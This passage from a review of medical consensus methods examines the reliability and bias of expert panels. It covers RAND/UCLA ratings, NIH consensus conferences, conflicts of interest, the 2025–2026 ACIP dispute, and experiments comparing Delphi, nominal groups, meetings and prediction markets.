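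These values are close to those in the 1998 replication, or better for hysterectomy, so changing the method made no more difference than changing the panellists. No coronary procedure was rated inappropriate by one method and appropriate or necessary by the other, and only 3 of 636 hysterectomy cases (0.5 per cent) were. Most disagreements must therefore have involved the middle category, "uncertain". That is reassuring for a doctor who treats the ratings as advice, but less so for an auditor who counts only the operations rated inappropriate. One postal panel per procedure is still a small sample, and the cataract result is a reason for caution.

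Practising doctors can serve as a much larger second panel. Ayanian, Landrum and Normand (1998) surveyed physicians about the use of coronary angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, after a heart attack. In most scenarios, the physicians agreed with an expert panel about whether it was appropriate. But doctors in New York, and those employed by health maintenance organisations (insurers that also provide care), rated it less appropriate than other doctors did. Experts and ordinary doctors may agree because they read the same journals, so their agreement is better evidence that the panel represented medical opinion than that its verdict was correct.

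### How consistent is a panel with itself?

Some disagreement between panels comes from mistakes rather than differences of opinion. A panellist rating hundreds of scenarios may get tired, misread one, or give two nearly identical patients quite different scores. McDonnell, Meijler and colleagues looked for such inconsistency in a Dutch panel of heart surgeons and of cardiologists who perform balloon procedures, which rated 1,126 scenarios in two rounds (*Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness*, 1996). Individual members were slightly inconsistent, but the panel as a whole was very consistent.

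Combining the ratings explains much of the difference. If nine panellists each make independent errors of about one point on the nine-point scale, their median is typically off by about 0.4 points. A single careless rating often doesn't change the median.

Agreement among the Dutch panellists increased between the rounds. Most verdicts stayed the same, but a significant number moved from uncertain to definite. McDonnell and colleagues had expected these changes and took them as a sign that panellists used the method logically. The changes also show that a panel's verdicts before and after its meeting can differ, even with the same people and list.

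A panel can be perfectly consistent and still reach a different verdict from another panel, because taking the median removes members' independent errors but not a bias they share. The Dutch study measured only the independent errors.

Software from Erasmus University in Rotterdam, described in a manual by Fitch and colleagues, blurs this distinction. It shows doctors what a panel thought about treatments for an enlarged prostate. The program fits a statistical model to the panel's ratings to remove random noise from individual scenarios, then displays the probability that the panel would find a treatment appropriate if the process were repeated. For an older man with severe symptoms, for example, this was 96 per cent for surgery and 98 per cent for a drug that relaxes the muscles around the prostate. According to the manual, these figures mean that "subsequent panels" would very probably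 agree. But the model uses only one panel's ratings, so it can't estimate how much the ratings of a panel with other members would differ. The hysterectomy replication suggests that the difference can be large.

### Did two conferences ever judge the same evidence?

Nobody seems to have run two NIH conferences in parallel on the same question. McGlynn and colleagues complained that the programme's results had not been shown to be replicable, and *SEaRCH™ expert panel process* describes the amount of research on reliability as a unique feature of RAND panels. The kappas above can't be applied to consensus statements, because they come from panels that rated fixed scenarios in private, while an NIH panel wrote free text and agreed on it by discussion.

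It would also be harder to tell whether two statements agreed. McGlynn and colleagues found that the level of detail varied considerably, even within a single statement. Two panels could both recommend an operation "for selected patients" but have different patients in mind, or they could give the same advice in different words. Panellists who rate a list of scenarios have to commit themselves, which exposes disagreements that a vaguer text would hide. A rating panel may therefore look less reliable than a conference only because its verdicts are precise enough to compare.

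Panels in different countries sometimes considered the same subject and could reach different answers. In February 1984 an NIH panel considered ultrasound scans in pregnancy, which 15 to 40 per cent of pregnant American women were then having. NIH's *Diagnostic Ultrasound Imaging in Pregnancy* (1984) lists 28 situations in which a scan can help, such as unexplained bleeding or suspected twins, but concludes that the data "do not allow a recommendation for routine screening at this time". Norway offers all pregnant women a scan at 17 to 19 weeks. The Norwegian Institute of Public Health's *Early ultrasound in routine pregnancy care* cites a 1995 conference of the Research Council of Norway for this policy.

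The second conference, held eleven years after the first, had more evidence to consider, but the difference probably isn't explained by better evidence that routine scans save babies. A later American trial, *Effect of prenatal ultrasound screening on perinatal outcome*, found that screening everyone gave no better results around the time of birth than scanning only when a doctor saw a reason to. It describes the earlier studies as mostly negative too.

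The panels may instead have wanted different things from a scan. The NIH panel accepted that routine scans detected more twins and malformations and dated pregnancies more accurately. It did not recommend routine scanning because the trials, which it considered inadequate, did not show that scans improved outcomes for mothers or babies. It also gave some weight to laboratory studies in which ultrasound had affected cells. Under the Norwegian policy, the scan is meant to show how many fetuses there are, whether they are alive, how old they are, where the placenta lies and whether development looks normal. Someone could accept every finding in the NIH statement and still think this information worth having.

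National habits also mattered. According to *Should ultrasound be used routinely* (1989), Germany and Sweden already required routine scans in their health services, and Europeans had little doubt that the scans were useful, while American doctors remained divided after the NIH conference. Where every woman already has a scan, a panel must decide whether to withdraw it rather than whether to introduce it.

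Andreasen (1988), in *Consensus Conferences in Different Countries*, gives a more general reason why such comparisons are poor tests of reliability. Some countries used conferences mainly to improve clinical practice, and medical experts dominated them. Others addressed the public and political decision makers. When two conferences disagree, the cause may be the evidence available, the question, the audience or the panel, and readers can't tell which from a single pair of statements.

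The NIH could have run a clean replication fairly easily in the programme's last years, when panellists received a systematic review and heard a fixed set of talks. It could have seated a second panel in the same hall and given it a separate room to write in, for little more than the cost of a dozen people's travel. The result would have covered only the last stage of the process, because both panels would have answered the same questions and heard the same speakers, all chosen by one planning committee. Keeping the two panels separate would have been harder at the 1984 ultrasound conference, where at least four of the panellists, including the chair, also gave talks.

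## How far do the choice of panellists and questions decide the answer?

Wortman, Vinokur and Sechrest, the University of Michigan researchers who evaluated the NIH programme, worried most about the choice of questions and panellists. They studied eight conferences from 1980 to 1982 in depth, following five of them as they happened. They also observed four planning meetings for later conferences and reviewed archive material on 32 of the 33 conferences the NIH had held by then.

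The main problem they found was selection bias in the organisers' choice of people and questions. According to Baratz, who summarises their work, the participants came from a fairly narrow part of biomedicine, and panellists and speakers were often acquaintances of NIH staff. The questions tended to reflect the staff's concerns, and most were about a technology's benefits and when doctors should use it. This bias could arise without anyone intending it, because a staff member who needs a biostatistician will probably think of one she has worked with, and he will probably share her idea of a good study.

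The evaluators couldn't rerun a conference with different panellists, so they had stronger evidence of how narrow the selection was than of how much it changed the verdicts. Two conferences give a better idea of how the choice of questions could affect the verdicts.

### The missing question about aspirin

Reye's syndrome is a rare and often fatal illness that damages the brain and liver, mostly in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Participants in the NIH conference on the syndrome reported that concern in Congress had hurried the subject onto the programme. An obvious question was whether aspirin, which many parents gave for the fever, made the syndrome more likely. The planners left this question out because it had no scientific answer yet.

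Members of the audience raised the subject anyway, some panellists were worried, and the panel had to add a brief section on it to its statement. Within a year the Centers for Disease Control (CDC), the federal public health agency, made a fairly definitive statement on the link.

The planners' decision fitted OMAR's preference for questions that a panel could answer from data. But a parent with a feverish child could not wait for the data. Other medicines also brought down a fever, so even a one-in-five chance that aspirin was dangerous would have been a good reason to use one of them instead. A panel could have advised this without claiming that the link was proven. The planners kept the question out because it was unsettled, although the conferences were meant to help with this sort of decision.

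### Who would pay for liver transplants?

The organisers of the 1983 conference on liver transplantation limited the panel to technical questions and excluded the question of payment, which caused difficulty because everyone knew that payment depended on the panel's answer. The operation was very expensive, and many of the patients were children, so the press covered their cases heavily and Congress pressed the NIH to act. Insurers were unlikely to pay for the operation if the panel called it experimental, but there would be a case for a government subsidy if the panel called it a therapy, with good survival and quality of life.

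The panel concluded that transplantation was a therapy for patients with end-stage liver disease and deserved wider use. Its statement did not address who should pay, how many people might need a transplant, or where the surgical teams and donor livers would come from. Markle and Chubin argue that payment still shaped the statement, in ways the participants did not recognise or at least did not admit.

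This is an inference about what people were thinking, and the panel may simply have found the newer results convincing. Survival had improved since NIH staff judged the operation experimental in 1980, partly because of ciclosporin, a drug that helps to prevent rejection of the new organ. But the word "therapy" was both a judgement on the survival figures and a signal to insurers, so a panellist who thought the evidence weak but wanted sick children to get the operation had a reason to overstate the evidence. If the organisers had asked about payment separately, the panel could have written that the results were promising but thin, and that insurers should pay for transplants at hospitals that recorded their patients' outcomes.

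More questions would not always have helped. A panellist at the conference on the health effects of obesity complained that the group had tried to answer too many, and researchers at RAND recommended defining problems carefully. NIH conferences already had four to six questions to answer in two and a half days, so adding cost and ethics would have meant dropping something else or holding a longer meeting.

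### What did the NIH change?

The evaluators did not publish their full findings until 1988, when the NIH had already adopted many of their recommendations and looked into others. By then, OMAR told planners in its guidelines to include opposing data and interpretations where scientists disagreed, and discouraged planning committee members from speaking at the conference they had planned. OMAR was also checking nominees for neutrality, and people rarely took part in more than one conference. Baratz describes these practices without tracing each one to the evaluation, so it isn't clear how many resulted from it.

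The evaluators concluded that, despite the changes, selection bias still threatened the programme's credibility, especially in the choice of questions and panellists. They also concluded that the format could not deal properly with controversial issues, although that was one of its main purposes. The new rules seem better suited to removing an obvious partisan than to widening the pool from which the NIH chose, because NIH staff still convened the committee that wrote the questions and nominated everyone else.

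Two people who had worked in the programme proposed stronger remedies. Perry, a former director of OMAR, wanted a broader and more systematic search for participants. Jacoby wanted a "separation of powers" between planners, speakers and panellists, so that no one filled more than one of these roles. This would have stopped the chair from serving on both the planning committee and the panel, an arrangement the NIH kept.

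### Do specialists favour their own procedures?

As with reliability, the best measurements come from panels whose members give ratings. Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus*, found 22 studies that compared members within groups and 30 that compared whole groups. Doctors who performed a procedure tended to rate it as more appropriate than other doctors did. People whose work would be judged against performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than others were. The review found no clear pattern by country, and little general evidence about any characteristic other than specialty.

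The effect was large in the cataract study described earlier, where the eye specialists hardly ever classed surgery as inappropriate. It was smaller on a panel that rated surgery for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in the body's main artery. *Effect of Panel Composition on Physician Ratings of Appropriateness* reports that the vascular surgeons' appropriateness ratings averaged 5.1 across 782 scenarios, compared with 4.5 for the other physicians. In the 221 scenarios rated for whether surgery was necessary, the averages were 6.8 and 5.8.

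Under the RAND/UCLA rules, a one-point difference in a few panellists' ratings can change the verdict. Suppose six non-surgeons rate a scenario 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 and 7, and three surgeons rate it 7, 7 and 8. The median of the nine ratings is 7, so the operation counts as appropriate. If three other doctors replace the surgeons and each rates the scenario one point lower, at 6, 6 and 7, the median drops to 6 and the operation counts as uncertain. No one on either panel holds an extreme view, and neither panel meets the usual test for disagreement. A panel's summary ratings may therefore hide marked disagreement between well-defined groups, as the aneurysm study warns.

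The largest direct test of the influence of members' characteristics comes from England. Carpenter, Hutchings and colleagues (2007), in *An experimental study of the influence of individual participant characteristics*, analysed the ratings of 346 clinicians in 20 groups, of which 16 met in person and four worked by post. Half of the groups consisted only of general practitioners (GPs), while the others mixed GPs with mental health professionals. For each of 64 scenarios, the clinicians rated from 1 to 9 whether one of four treatments was a good option for chronic fatigue syndrome, irritable bowel syndrome or chronic back pain. They did this before and after seeing their group's answers.

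Each profession was keener on different treatments. For chronic fatigue syndrome, the statistical model gives these differences in the first round:

| Treatment | Mental health professionals' ratings compared with GPs' |
|---|---|
| Cognitive behavioural therapy | 1.2 points higher |
| Behavioural therapy | 0.6 points higher |
| Brief psychodynamic therapy | 0.3 points lower |
| Antidepressants | 0.3 points lower |

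The differences by age and sex were smaller. Clinicians favoured treating irritable bowel syndrome over chronic fatigue syndrome by about 0.14 points more than clinicians ten years younger did. Women gave ratings about 0.3 points higher when the researchers told them to imagine ideal resources instead of those of the National Health Service, while men's ratings did not rise. Carpenter and colleagues doubted that such differences would matter except in borderline cases. They tested 18 possible interactions in each model without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two of the smaller findings could be due to chance.

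Discussion did not remove the differences between professions. Members moved towards their group's median by about 0.3 points for every point they had started away from it, but mental health professionals also shifted slightly further in favour of cognitive behavioural therapy than GPs did. Together, these estimates imply that about four fifths of the original 1.2-point gap would remain after the second round. GPs in mixed groups also gave ratings similar to those of GPs in GP-only groups. A mixed panel's verdict therefore differed from a GP-only panel's mainly because it included different people's ratings, not because its members had persuaded one another.

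This experiment was large, and its analysis allows for the non-independence of each person's 64 ratings, which many earlier studies ignored. But fewer than one in ten of the invited clinicians took part. The participants were also ordinary practitioners, not recognised experts, and they were judging conditions with unclear causes, where professional outlook may affect ratings more than it would for a broken hip.

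None of these studies can show which specialty is right. A surgeon may rate an operation highly because she earns her living from it, because she mostly remembers the patients who did well, or because she knows the complication rate has fallen since the trials. The finding on performance criteria suggests self-interest plays some part. Whatever the cause, the mix of specialties influences the result, and readers can't allow for this if they don't know the mix. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* cites a study of 431 guidelines from specialty societies, 67 per cent of which did not report what types of professional had taken part.

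### Do financial ties make recommendations more favourable?

A conflict of interest is a situation in which a secondary interest, such as a surgeon's income from operating, could unduly influence someone's professional judgement. A person can have a conflict and still judge fairly. Most research on conflicts has examined payments from drug and device companies, which are easier to identify than loyalty to a theory.

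Such payments are common, and guideline authors often fail to declare them. A Danish study, *Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines*, checked 254 authors of 45 guidelines and found that 135 of them (53 per cent) had conflicts. Most of the 135 had worked for companies as consultants, advisers or employees, or had taken part in company-supported talks and teaching. Only one guideline contained a disclosure statement, and it covered three of its four authors. *Conflict of Interest in Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (Norris, Holmer and colleagues, 2011) found only 12 studies of the subject, nine of them American. In most of the guidelines those studies examined, at least some authors had ties to industry.

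It is harder to tell whether the ties change the advice. Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues (2020), in *Conflicts of interest in clinical guidelines, advisory committee reports, opinion pieces*, reviewed studies that compared documents by authors with and without conflicts of interest. The journal version of their review, *Association between conflicts of interest and favourable recommendations in clinical guidelines*, covers 21 studies and gives a relative risk of 1.26, with a confidence interval of 1.09 to 1.44. So if 50 of every 100 documents by unconflicted authors favoured a drug, about 63 of every 100 by conflicted authors would, with a plausible range of about 55 to 72.

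That figure combines guidelines and committee reports with opinion pieces and narrative reviews, in which a single author can write more or less what they like. For guidelines alone, *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites the same relative risk of 1.26, but with an interval of 0.93 to 1.69. This estimate is based on much less evidence, and conflicts may make no difference or even make recommendations slightly less favourable.

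Nejstgaard and colleagues also warn about confounding: something else may explain both the payments and the favourable advice. A company will naturally hire doctors who already think well of its drug, and they may think well of it because it works. From these studies, readers can expect somewhat more favourable advice from authors with company ties, but the studies are weaker evidence of what the same authors would have advised had they refused the money. Nejstgaard and colleagues could not determine whether non-financial conflicts affect recommendations.

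### Should panels exclude experts with conflicts?

Much of the case for excluding experts rests on how they handle evidence rather than on their financial interests. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* (Fretheim, Schünemann and Oxman, 2006), a background review for the World Health Organization, describes two studies of this. One compared clinical experts' advice in textbooks and leading journals with the combined results of randomised trials of heart attack treatments, and found that the experts' recommendations often disagreed with the trials. The other found that people writing reviews of research who had more expertise in the subject held stronger opinions before they started, spent less time on the review and used less systematic methods. If this is typical, a panel of leading specialists may know the most about a treatment and still be poor at weighing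 the studies of it.

Excluding people with a stake in the answer can also deprive a panel of knowledge it needs. A surgeon who does the operation may be the only person who knows that many patients in ordinary hospitals are too frail for it. In some fields, nearly every experienced researcher has worked with a company because companies pay for most of the trials. Without those people, the panel depends on whatever its speakers choose to mention, as the NIH's neutral panels did. Exclusion rules also miss some conflicts of interest. A rule about company payments would remove a cardiologist who once gave a paid lecture, but not a surgeon with no company ties whose whole income depends on the procedure.

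The National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which writes guidelines for the British health service, let experts advise its guideline groups without giving them a vote. Under the rules that Fretheim and colleagues quote, experts could sit with the group and "enter fully into any discussion", but they were to stay out of the final wording. The group's full members included health professionals, who represented the point of view of those giving care. This arrangement resembles the NIH's division between speakers and panel, except that NICE's experts stayed for the group's discussions, so members could question them whenever a doubt arose.

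Letting experts advise without voting is a sensible compromise, but they can still dominate the discussion, and Fretheim and colleagues found no trial that compared this arrangement with one in which experts voted. They recommend broad groups that "include or have access to" subject experts, based partly on logic and on what other organisations do. They accept the evidence that a group's composition changes its recommendations, but acknowledge that this evidence does not show which composition gives the best ones.

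Many organisations have chosen a weaker rule, under which most panel members must be free of conflicts of interest. *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines* found that, of 41 organisations with such a rule, 25 (61 per cent) had produced a guideline in which most committee members disclosed financial relationships with biomedical companies. A rule that isn't applied may be worse than no rule, because readers who know about it will assume that the panel met it.

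### Federal panels in 2025 and 2026

These rules all assume that whoever applies them wants a fair panel. Recent disputes in the United States have been about the officials who choose the panels.

In 2025 the FDA's commissioner, Marty Makary, began convening expert panels outside the agency's standing advisory committees. The agency chose the participants, who discussed a subject in public without voting. In July one panel considered hormone treatment for the menopause and another considered antidepressants in pregnancy. The American College of Obstetricians and Gynecologists objected that the antidepressant panel was unbalanced and gave too little attention to the harm that untreated depression can do. The Department of Health and Human Services, which oversees the FDA, rejected claims that the panels were one-sided and defended the participants as independent experts. In November the FDA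 announced that it would remove boxed warnings from many menopausal hormone products. When a panel doesn't vote or agree on a statement, the choice of participants determines almost everything the public hears.

The dispute over the vaccine committee has gone much further. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP), founded in 1964, advises the CDC on who should get which vaccines. Its recommendations, once the CDC adopts them, affect what insurers cover, and since 1993 the committee has decided which vaccines a federal programme provides free to children. Under its established procedure, described in IDSA Reporter's *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (2026), working groups review the evidence. The committee then discusses it in public, using a framework that includes benefits, harms, values, cost and feasibility, before voting. So the committee had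 much of what critics had wanted from the NIH, including a vote, a wider set of questions and an organised review of the evidence.

In June 2025 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary and a long-time anti-vaccine activist, removed all 17 members of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) and chose their replacements. He argued that conflicts of interest had made the committee a rubber stamp for new vaccines. CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access*, a report strongly critical of Kennedy, describes the new members as people who had cast doubt on vaccine safety. It adds that Kennedy had himself made millions of dollars working with lawyers suing a vaccine manufacturer.

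The committee's previous members had recommended that every newborn get a hepatitis B vaccine. The new members soon voted to leave the decision to parents and doctors for babies whose mothers test negative for the virus. They also weakened the recommendation for COVID-19 vaccines. Kevin Ault, a former member, told CIDRAP that the committee had concentrated on one of dozens of studies of the hepatitis B dose. If he is right, changing the members also changed which evidence the committee considered, despite its formal framework.

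The American Academy of Pediatrics, the Infectious Diseases Society of America and other medical groups sued. On 16 March 2026 federal judge Brian Murphy found that Kennedy had not complied with the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires advisory panels to be balanced, and had picked "distinctly unqualified" people. Murphy blocked 13 appointees from serving and set aside the votes taken under Kennedy. He also blocked the CDC's January cut to the number of vaccines recommended for children, which CIDRAP reported was from 17 to 11.

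The government appealed only against the block on the 13 appointees. Raymond (2026), in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*, reports the hearing on 6 October. The government's lawyer argued that the order had left the committee without enough members to act, and that Kennedy could not safely appoint others because the court might block them too. The medical groups' lawyer called the order an important protection for public health. David Barron, the appeals court's chief judge, criticised Murphy for not explaining what gave him the authority to block the appointees. The court could therefore decide the appeal on the limits of a judge's powers, without ruling on what makes a panel balanced or its members qualified.

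HHS rewrote the committee's charter in June 2026. The new charter narrows the committee's role in recommending vaccines and puts more weight on other ways to prevent disease. CIDRAP reports that the old charter required expertise in vaccines and that the new one changes the qualifications for members. HHS says the revision makes the committee more transparent, accountable and efficient and preserves its mission. A lawyer for the paediatricians called it an attempt "to make things look better on paper".

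Each side accuses the other's panel of bias, but they mean different things by it. Kennedy objected to members' ties to the vaccine industry, while his opponents object to the new members' lack of expertise and existing views. A rule against financial ties would not address his opponents' objections. The NIH's old test, which excluded anyone with a published position on the question, would have kept many vaccine researchers off the committee along with many of their critics.

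The committee cancelled two meetings and held none between the March ruling and the October hearing. Rochelle Walensky, a professor of medicine at Harvard, told a conference that autumn that the court order prevented the committee from meeting, which left several questions unanswered, including whether to recommend an extra early measles dose during the current outbreak. Medical societies have issued their own recommendations, but Jason Goldman, a former president of the American College of Physicians, said they lack the resources to replace the committee and called their work "a Band-Aid". HHS is accepting nominations for new members until 31 December 2026. The Infectious Diseases Society, which is still a party to the lawsuit, has urged qualified experts to apply.

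## Which method gives the most accurate and consistent judgements?

A panel's verdict may depend on the procedure it follows as well as on its members and questions. To isolate the effect of procedure, researchers give several groups the same task, have some talk freely while others use Delphi or the nominal group technique, and score the results. Groups using a formal method have usually done as well as groups that talk freely, or somewhat better, but no formal method has clearly outperformed the others.

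It is difficult to measure how accurate a panel's judgements are, because panels consider questions whose answers nobody knows, such as which patients should have bypass surgery. Most experimenters have therefore used questions with known answers, and have mostly recruited students to answer them.

### Nineteen experiments from 1969 to 1991

Murphy and colleagues found 19 studies that compared the quality of decisions made by different methods. Sixteen compared at least two of Delphi, the nominal group technique and ordinary meetings, and the other three compared Delphi or the nominal group technique with another formal method. The table counts the results of those 16 studies by type of task. "Better" and "worse" describe the first method named in each column, and "mixed" refers to a study in which Delphi did best in groups of six but not in groups of three.

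| Task | Nominal groups against ordinary meetings | Delphi against ordinary meetings | Nominal groups against Delphi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating probabilities, forecasting | 2 better, 2 no difference | 1 better, 3 no difference | 1 better, 2 no difference |
| Almanac questions | 1 no difference | 1 better, 1 mixed | 1 mixed |
| Ranking items | 1 better, 1 no difference, 1 worse | 1 better, 1 worse | 1 worse |
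| Generating ideas | 2 better | 1 better | 1 no difference |
| Role-play about managing staff | none | none | 1 no difference |
| Total | 5 better, 4 no difference, 1 worse | 4 better, 3 no difference, 1 worse, 1 mixed | 1 better, 4 no difference, 1 worse, 1 mixed |

The nominal group technique did better than ordinary meetings in five studies and worse in one. But if the two were equally good and each result were a coin toss, the technique would still win at least five of the six 11 per cent of the time. For Delphi's record of four wins to one, the figure is 19 per cent. Counting wins also gives every study the same weight, although one of Delphi's wins comes from a RAND experiment with a single group per method and another from a study with 20 groups per method. In the RAND experiment, the Delphi group was closer to the truth on 13 questions and the discussion group on seven.

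In that larger study, Andrew Van de Ven and André Delbecq asked students, housing staff and academics to define the job of a student dormitory councillor. They scored the groups on how many ideas they produced and how satisfied the members were, not on accuracy. In another of the idea-generation studies, nurse supervisors reported how often they had tried to put their solutions into practice over the following month. These results are useful to a panel that needs a full list of treatments to consider, but we can learn little from them about whether a panel would judge correctly that a treatment works. Without the idea-generation studies, the nominal group technique did better than ordinary meetings in only three studies, no differently in four and worse in one.

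The ranking tasks do have a rough standard of accuracy. In a typical one, devised by NASA, participants imagine being stranded on the moon and rank a list of items by their value for survival, and the researchers compare this ranking with one made by experts. Two of these studies also included groups that received only written advice on how to reach agreement, such as not to argue for their own ranking and not to change their minds just to avoid conflict. In both studies these groups did better than the nominal groups. Written advice alone may therefore provide some of the benefit of a formal method.

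Part of the inconsistency probably comes from how researchers ran each method. The nominal group technique tended to do better when a study used trained facilitators and kept the round where members present ideas in turn, although it did worst in one study that followed the standard procedure. Only two studies ran Delphi entirely by post, and in both it beat ordinary meetings. Five others put the respondents in one room, sometimes behind partitions, which may have weakened the anonymity that Delphi depends on.

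Murphy and colleagues concluded that formal methods generally perform as well as informal ones or better, but that it is hard to tell which formal method is best. An organiser therefore risks little by using a formal method, though the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### How much does a group add to an average?

An organiser can also collect private answers and average them without feedback or discussion. This is cheaper than the methods above, so it is the natural benchmark for them. Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, reviewed the experiments on Delphi and found that it beat such averages in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. If Delphi were no better than an average, it would win at least 12 of the 14 comparisons that were not ties less than 1 per cent of the time. Delphi also beat ordinary meetings in five studies, lost in one and tied in two,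 but it had no consistent advantage over other structured methods.

A round of feedback seems to improve on the plain average, but this count does not show by how much. Rowe and Wright also warn that laboratory versions of Delphi differ from what its inventors intended. Experimenters often paid little attention to how much the panellists knew or what kind of feedback they received, and there are reasons to think that a Delphi run to the ideal specification would do better. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published alongside the review, notes that validation studies are few and often don't report the conditions under which they were run, so it is hard to tell which parts of the procedure improve accuracy.

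In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) measured how much each method added. They randomly assigned 227 students at the University of Pennsylvania to 44 groups, 11 for each method, mostly with four to six members. Each group had an hour to estimate ten percentages. For example, groups were told that 4.1 per cent of Americans were aged 65 or over in 1900 and asked to estimate the share in 2000. Accurate groups earned extra money.

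The fourth method was a prediction market, in which participants trade contracts whose final value depends on the answer to a question. Here, each contract paid the correct percentage in play money. The contract on older Americans opened at 4.1, so a student who believed the true figure was 12 would expect to profit by buying. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, and the last price is the group's estimate. Like Delphi respondents, the traders were anonymous, but they could not give reasons. The three best traders in each group won small cash prizes.

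Errors are in percentage points. The third and fourth columns show how much each method reduced the error compared with the members' own first answers and with a plain average of those answers. For markets, these two columns cover only the six groups whose members wrote down an answer before trading.

| Method | Average error | Reduction compared with individuals | Reduction compared with plain average | Questions significantly better or worse than meetings |
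|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 3.60 | 0.54 | 2 better, 0 worse |
| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 3.10 | 0.41 | 1 better, 1 worse |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 | 3.05 | 0.17 | 0 better, 3 worse |
| Ordinary meetings | 7.21 | not measured | not measured | – |

The overall differences between the four methods were not statistically significant. Only Delphi was significantly more accurate than the plain average, and only by about half a percentage point. Averaging accounted for roughly 85 per cent of Delphi's advantage over individuals, and for an even larger share with the other two methods. Averaging the students' answers to the first questionnaire would therefore have produced nearly as good estimates without any further steps.

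An earlier forecasting study by Janet Sniezek, which Murphy and colleagues describe, suggests that interaction is least useful when individual errors are random. On one such problem, the plain average was significantly more accurate than Delphi or an ordinary meeting. Averaging already cancels random errors, so further rounds have little left to correct and may introduce new errors. Interaction can help more when people share a bias, but only if someone in the group knows better and can persuade the others.

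### Markets and the satisfaction of members

Before the experiment, eight specialists, chosen mainly for their experience with prediction markets, expected the markets to come second to Delphi. Markets also have a good reputation for forecasting elections. Graefe and Armstrong cite a comparison with 964 polls from five American presidential elections, in which prices on the Iowa Electronic Markets were closer to the result than the poll 74 per cent of the time. But that advantage disappeared when other researchers averaged and adjusted the polls, so here too most of the improvement came from averaging.

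The small markets in the experiment may have done poorly because traders could not explain their reasoning. A student who knew the right figure could push the price towards it, but the others couldn't tell whether that student knew the answer or was guessing. Students also rated the markets by far the hardest method to take part in. A medical panel would face a further obstacle because a market needs an outcome to determine the payouts. Traders could bet on the death rate in a trial that will report next year, but no event will settle whether an operation is appropriate for a frail patient of 80.

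The students preferred methods in which they talked to each other. Nominal groups got the best ratings on seven of eight attributes, including cooperation, effectiveness and satisfaction with the process. Ordinary meetings came second on six, and markets last on six. Delphi respondents perceived the most disagreement but were the most confident in their group's answers, followed by participants in nominal groups, markets and ordinary meetings. Accuracy followed the same order, but with only four methods, such a match would occur by chance one time in 24.

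Panellists' satisfaction matters if they have to defend the result to colleagues, but the evidence on it conflicts. In a study by Hornsby and colleagues that Murphy and colleagues describe, groups decided how much four jobs should pay. Delphi respondents were the most satisfied, followed by members of ordinary meetings and then members of nominal groups.

### Doctors and therapists in Delphi and nominal groups

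These experiments don't show how clinicians would judge a clinical question. *A comparison of formal consensus methods used for developing clinical guidelines* (Hutchings, Raine and colleagues, 2006) compared four Delphi groups with four nominal groups. The 213 participants, GPs and mental health professionals in England, rated the same four treatments for chronic fatigue, irritable bowel and back pain as in the experiment on professional background described earlier. The nominal groups met between the two rounds of private ratings, while the Delphi groups worked entirely by post.

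The study found no clear overall difference between the two methods in how well their ratings matched the research evidence. The odds ratio was 1.13, where 1 means no difference, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.79 to 1.61. If one method matched the research on half of the scenarios, the other would match it on about 53 per cent, and plausibly on anywhere from 44 to 62 per cent. A very large difference is therefore unlikely, but the difference could still be big enough to matter to a guideline developer.

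The choice of method changed some verdicts. Nominal groups ended up favouring cognitive behavioural therapy and antidepressants more than Delphi groups did. This fits an analysis of these groups and 12 others, in which Carpenter and colleagues found that postal groups shifted about 0.15 points less in favour of treatment between rounds. A difference of that size would matter only for ratings near a cut-off.

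Members of the nominal groups agreed more closely with each other than members of the Delphi groups did. They already agreed more closely in the first round, before they had met, so the meeting can't fully explain the difference. People who volunteer to attend a meeting may be more alike than those who volunteer to fill in a form, or the difference may have arisen by chance, as there were only eight groups.

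The Delphi verdicts were more repeatable, with kappas of 0.88 and 0.89, compared with 0.41 and 0.65 for the nominal groups, even though members of each nominal group agreed more with one another.

This looks like a clear win for Delphi, but the groups were of very different sizes. Carpenter and colleagues report that 169 people completed both rounds in the four postal groups, or about 42 per group, while the groups that met had about 11 members each. A median of 42 ratings is more stable than a median of 11, whatever the procedure. The Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a test becomes when it is made longer, gives a rough idea of the effect. If groups of one size have reliability r, groups k times as large should have:

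reliability = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is 42/11, or about 3.8, so reliabilities of 0.41 and 0.65 would rise to about 0.73 and 0.88. These figures are approximate because the formula is meant for correlations rather than kappas and assumes members judge independently. But they suggest that group size alone could account for most of Delphi's advantage.

The rest might come from the meetings themselves, since discussion may move each group in a different direction. Carpenter and colleagues found only a small effect of this kind, with groups differing in their average shift between rounds by a standard deviation of about 0.07 points after allowing for who was in them. However, an average over 64 scenarios would hide a discussion that raised some ratings and lowered others. The postal RAND/UCLA panel tested by Washington and colleagues agreed with panels that met about as well as those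 panels agreed with each other, which also fits the explanation by size.

It may not matter much to an organiser whether the reliability comes from the method or from the number of participants, because forty people can answer a questionnaire but can't usefully discuss 64 scenarios in a day. Hutchings and colleagues suggest a hybrid that would combine Delphi's reliability with the better understanding of disagreements that a meeting provides. For example, a large postal panel could supply the ratings, and a smaller group could meet to find out why they differ.

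### Do results from students apply to experts?

Students guessing the share of older people in the American population differ in several ways from specialists evaluating trials, and these differences do not all favour the same method.

The students in the experiments were equals with nothing at stake, so they faced little of the pressure that anonymity protects people from. The experiments may therefore understate how much Delphi and private voting help a real panel, where members may have to contradict a professor or have a livelihood that depends on one of the answers. Graefe and Armstrong make this argument themselves, and expect meetings to do worse where there is a hierarchy.

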